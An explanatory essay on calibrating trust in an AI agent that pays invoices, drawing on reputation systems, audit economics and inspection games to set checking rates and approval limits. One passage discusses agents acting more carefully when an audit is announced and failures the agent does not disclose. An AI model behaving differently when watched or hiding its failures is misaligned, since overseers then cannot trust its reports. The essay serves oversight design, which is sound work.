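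A steady forgetting factor suits gradual change. For a model update, the company can instead shrink the old counts once, on the day of the update. If it keeps a quarter of their weight, the October record of 38 and two becomes 9.5 and 0.5, and the estimate falls from 92.9% to 87.5%. If the vendor or the underlying design has changed completely, starting the counts again is safer.

This only works if the company knows about the update. Its contract should require the operator to announce new models and major changes to the runtime. The company can also have the new version prepare last month's payments again without sending them, and compare the results with the correct payments.

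#### When the task gets harder

A company that has seen an agent pay two hundred domestic invoices correctly still knows little about whether the agent can handle foreign currencies or negotiate a refund. The company should keep a separate record for each kind of task, but if it splits the tasks too finely, each record will contain too few results to be useful.

A compromise is to start a related task with a small share of the old record. Carrying over 10% of October's results would give 3.8 good ones and 0.2 bad ones, for an estimate of 80%. The new task's results would soon outweigh the old ones.

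#### Rare and severe failures

Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance per invoice of sending $20,000 to a fraudster. The expected loss is $20 per invoice, twice that of a 5% chance of a $200 mistake. But someone who checked sixty invoices would find no such fraud 94% of the time, so a clean record is almost no evidence that the danger is absent.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving valuable transactions more weight, so that many trivial successes can't produce a high rating. They describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built by praising each other and making honest sales first.

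The check wouldn't reveal a failure that has never happened, so the company has to cap how much it can lose from a single failure, for example with a limit on each payment and a separate account that holds only the money for the current batch.

#### When the agent behaves differently where records exist

All these estimates assume that the checked work resembles the rest. Sixty clean checks on payments made through a logged gateway don't put an upper limit on the failure rate for payments made by a route without a log. An agent might also work more carefully when its instructions mention an audit, and Advani's tests gave tentative evidence that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can check them.

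After the agent has finished, the company should choose which invoices to check and keep the choice out of any file the agent can read. It can also compare announced checks with unannounced ones. If 2 of 200 announced checks found a failure but 12 of 200 unannounced ones did, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the company should discard the results of the announced checks.

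### Operators that can start again under a new name

An agent's bad record is useless if the operator can abandon it, and an operator can rename an agent in a minute and present it as a new product. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem among internet users in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They mention a woman who invented illnesses to gain sympathy in an online support group and joined another group each time one found her out.

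In their model, strangers meet at random in each round and either cooperate or exploit each other, and they occasionally make mistakes. After every round, newcomers replace a share $\alpha$ of the players. If nobody can change names, players can sustain nearly full cooperation by punishing anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. If new names are free, a cheater can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer.

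The remedy is to make being a newcomer unpleasant. Established players sometimes exploit newcomers, who accept this as the price of a good reputation. Friedman and Resnick call it "paying your dues". It deters cheats, but honest newcomers pay as well. For a large population in which mistakes are rare, the average payoff is

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha},$$

where 1 means full cooperation. If 10% of players leave each round, the result is about 95%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement with free new names can do significantly better, as long as fewer than 30% leave each round.

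This justifies the company in treating every new agent with some suspicion, even though most are probably harmless. A new agent would start with a low spending limit, and the company would check every invoice. The operator could also post a bond, which it forfeits if the agent causes a loss and hides it. However, a large bond would shut out small but honest operators, and a neutral party has to decide when the operator forfeits it.

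The company can reduce the problem by attaching the record to the operator's legal identity instead of the agent's name. Friedman and Resnick propose a stronger version, in which an intermediary issues each participant only one pseudonym per community for life. A company registration number serves a similar purpose, but a determined fraudster can register another company.

#### Using other customers' experience

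A new operator may offer references. Jøsang and Ismail's formula discounts a reference according to how reliable the person giving it has been. Suppose another customer reports 100 good jobs and no bad ones. If the company has confirmed three of that customer's earlier reports and found none false, the formula counts the 100 jobs as about three. If it has confirmed 30, they count as about 23. References from strangers should therefore hardly affect the first spending limit.

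### Which reports are worth checking

Checks cost money, so it helps to know which reports need them. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analysed a similar problem in finance. A firm borrows money for a project, and only the firm knows how much the project earned unless somebody pays for an audit.

The firm must repay the same amount for every result the lender doesn't audit, since otherwise it would always report the one with the smallest repayment. The firm therefore pays a fixed amount when the project does well, and pays less when the project does badly, but only after an audit. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best fixed rule is to audit only results below some threshold. This resembles an ordinary loan, in which the lender examines the books when the borrower defaults.

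If an operator earns a fee for each paid invoice, the company should check its reports of success, because the operator gains from making them. Lenders likewise audit bad results because borrowers gain from reporting them. The company can usually accept an admission of failure without checking it, although it should look at the bank's list before paying the invoice again.

Townsend's result also explains why insurance policies often leave small losses to the customer: verifying a small loss can cost more than the loss itself. The company and the operator could agree that the operator compensates only losses above $100, so that they don't spend time arguing about a $15 late fee.

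Townsend shows that random audits can do better than a fixed rule. In an example with two possible results, a lender that always audits when the borrower reports the bad result can audit somewhat less often without giving the borrower a reason to lie, and save part of the audit cost. This assumes that an audit always reveals the truth.

### How often to check when the operator might cheat

Inspection games address how often to check. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as surely and as early as possible. The theory began with arms control, and the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also covers auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

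Suppose the operator would gain $g$ by concealing a failed batch and lose $L$ if the company found out. If the company checks a batch with probability $p$, concealment pays on average only when $(1-p)g > pL$. The lowest probability that removes the temptation is

$$p^* = \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

This formula is a special case of one in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014). If concealing a failure would save the operator a $500 refund but risk a $9,500 contract, $p^*$ is 5%, so the company has to check 5% of batches. If the operator risked only $500, the company would have to check half. When checks catch only 60% of concealed failures, the company has to divide $p^*$ by 0.6, which raises 5% to 8.3%.

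A larger penalty therefore lets the company check less often. But if the penalty is very harsh, a false alarm would badly hurt an honest operator, so the company shouldn't rely on such a penalty unless its checks are accurate.

#### Announcing the rate but not the dates

If the operator always behaved honestly, the company would be tempted to stop checking to save money, and the operator could then cheat safely. So unless the company commits to a checking schedule, both sides act unpredictably and some cheating remains. Von Stengel, building on Michael Maschler's 1966 work, shows that the inspector does better by publicly committing to a random schedule. The inspected party then gains nothing by cheating and behaves legally.

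The company could commit in the contract to checking each batch with a probability of 10%, and pick the batches by a random draw that the operator can verify afterwards. The operator would know how often to expect checks but not when they will happen.

#### Budgets that run out

In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party can count them. If the inspector commits to a schedule, that party acts legally while any inspections remain. Once they run out, it commits a violation in every remaining period in which it can still gain from one. A company that does its only audit of the year in February therefore has no deterrent until the next year.

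If the company can run only one audit over four quarters, and the penalty equals the gain from one violation, von Stengel's solution is a 20% chance of an audit in each of the first three quarters and a 40% chance in the last. The last quarter gets more because an operator that waits that long will know whether the audit has already happened. The best schedule doesn't depend on the number of undetected violations, which the company can't know.

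A separate draw for each batch avoids the problem, because the operator can never know that the checks are over. If each monthly batch has a one-in-twelve chance of being audited, the company would average one audit a year, but 35% of years would have none. A higher chance of audit would make such years rarer but cost more.

These calculations apply to the operator, a business with money to lose, but less clearly to the agent. A language model doesn't pay the penalty, and one with no memory of earlier batches can't learn from it. Unpredictable checks on the agent are useful mainly because they measure its ordinary behaviour.

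### Setting limits, approvals and checks

The failure bound can be turned directly into an approval limit. Let $u$ be the upper bound on the failure rate and $c$ the cost of having a manager approve one payment. If a failure loses the whole amount and the manager would catch it, approval is worthwhile for any payment above

$$A = \frac{c}{u}.$$

With an approval cost of $5 and perfect checks, the limit grows with the agent's record:

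| Clean checks in a row | Largest payment without approval |
|---|---|
| 20 | $36 |
| 60 | $103 |
| 400 | $670 |
| 3,000 | $5,000 |

These limits are cautious, because the company can often recover some of the money and a hurried manager won't catch every mistake. They still show that a good record should widen an agent's freedom slowly, and that sixty clean checks aren't enough to let an agent make $2,000 payments alone.

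The agent's total spending needs its own cap. No realistic number of clean checks rules out a rare disaster, so the company should base this cap on what it can afford to lose and keep it however good the agent's record becomes.

The company should keep the automatic comparison with the bank's list no matter how good the agent's record is. The company can reduce the checks that take a person's time, but it still needs enough of them to deter the operator and to notice if the agent gets worse. If 10% of invoices start to go wrong and the company checks one invoice in ten, it would find the first failure after an average of 100 invoices, or two and a half months, even if its checks caught every error in the invoices it examined.

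Trust should fall faster than it rises, because an unnecessary check costs a few dollars and a missed failure can cost thousands. The company should write down its rules before it sees the results:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A long run of clean random checks | Raise the approval limit for that task, and check less by hand |
| A failure that the agent disclosed | Keep the level of checking, and restrict the affected kind of payment until somebody fixes the cause |
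| A failure that the agent didn't disclose | Return to checking every invoice |
| A new model or a major change to the runtime | Shrink the old record and recalculate the limits |
| A receipt that contradicts the bank's final record | Stop relying on that signer until the operator explains it |
| Proof that the operator altered records | Cancel the agent's access and recheck earlier batches |

The company's response also has to fit the cause of each failure. Having a manager approve every payment would have prevented neither of the October failures. The runtime resent INV-2317 after the point when a manager would have approved it, and the agent never requested a payment for INV-2329, so a manager would have had nothing to approve. The company should first require an idempotency key for each invoice, and have a program compare the agent's payments with the approved list before the agent can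 report that it has finished. Manager approval of every payment in November is still reasonable at the agent's present failure rate, and it would protect against a wrong amount or account.
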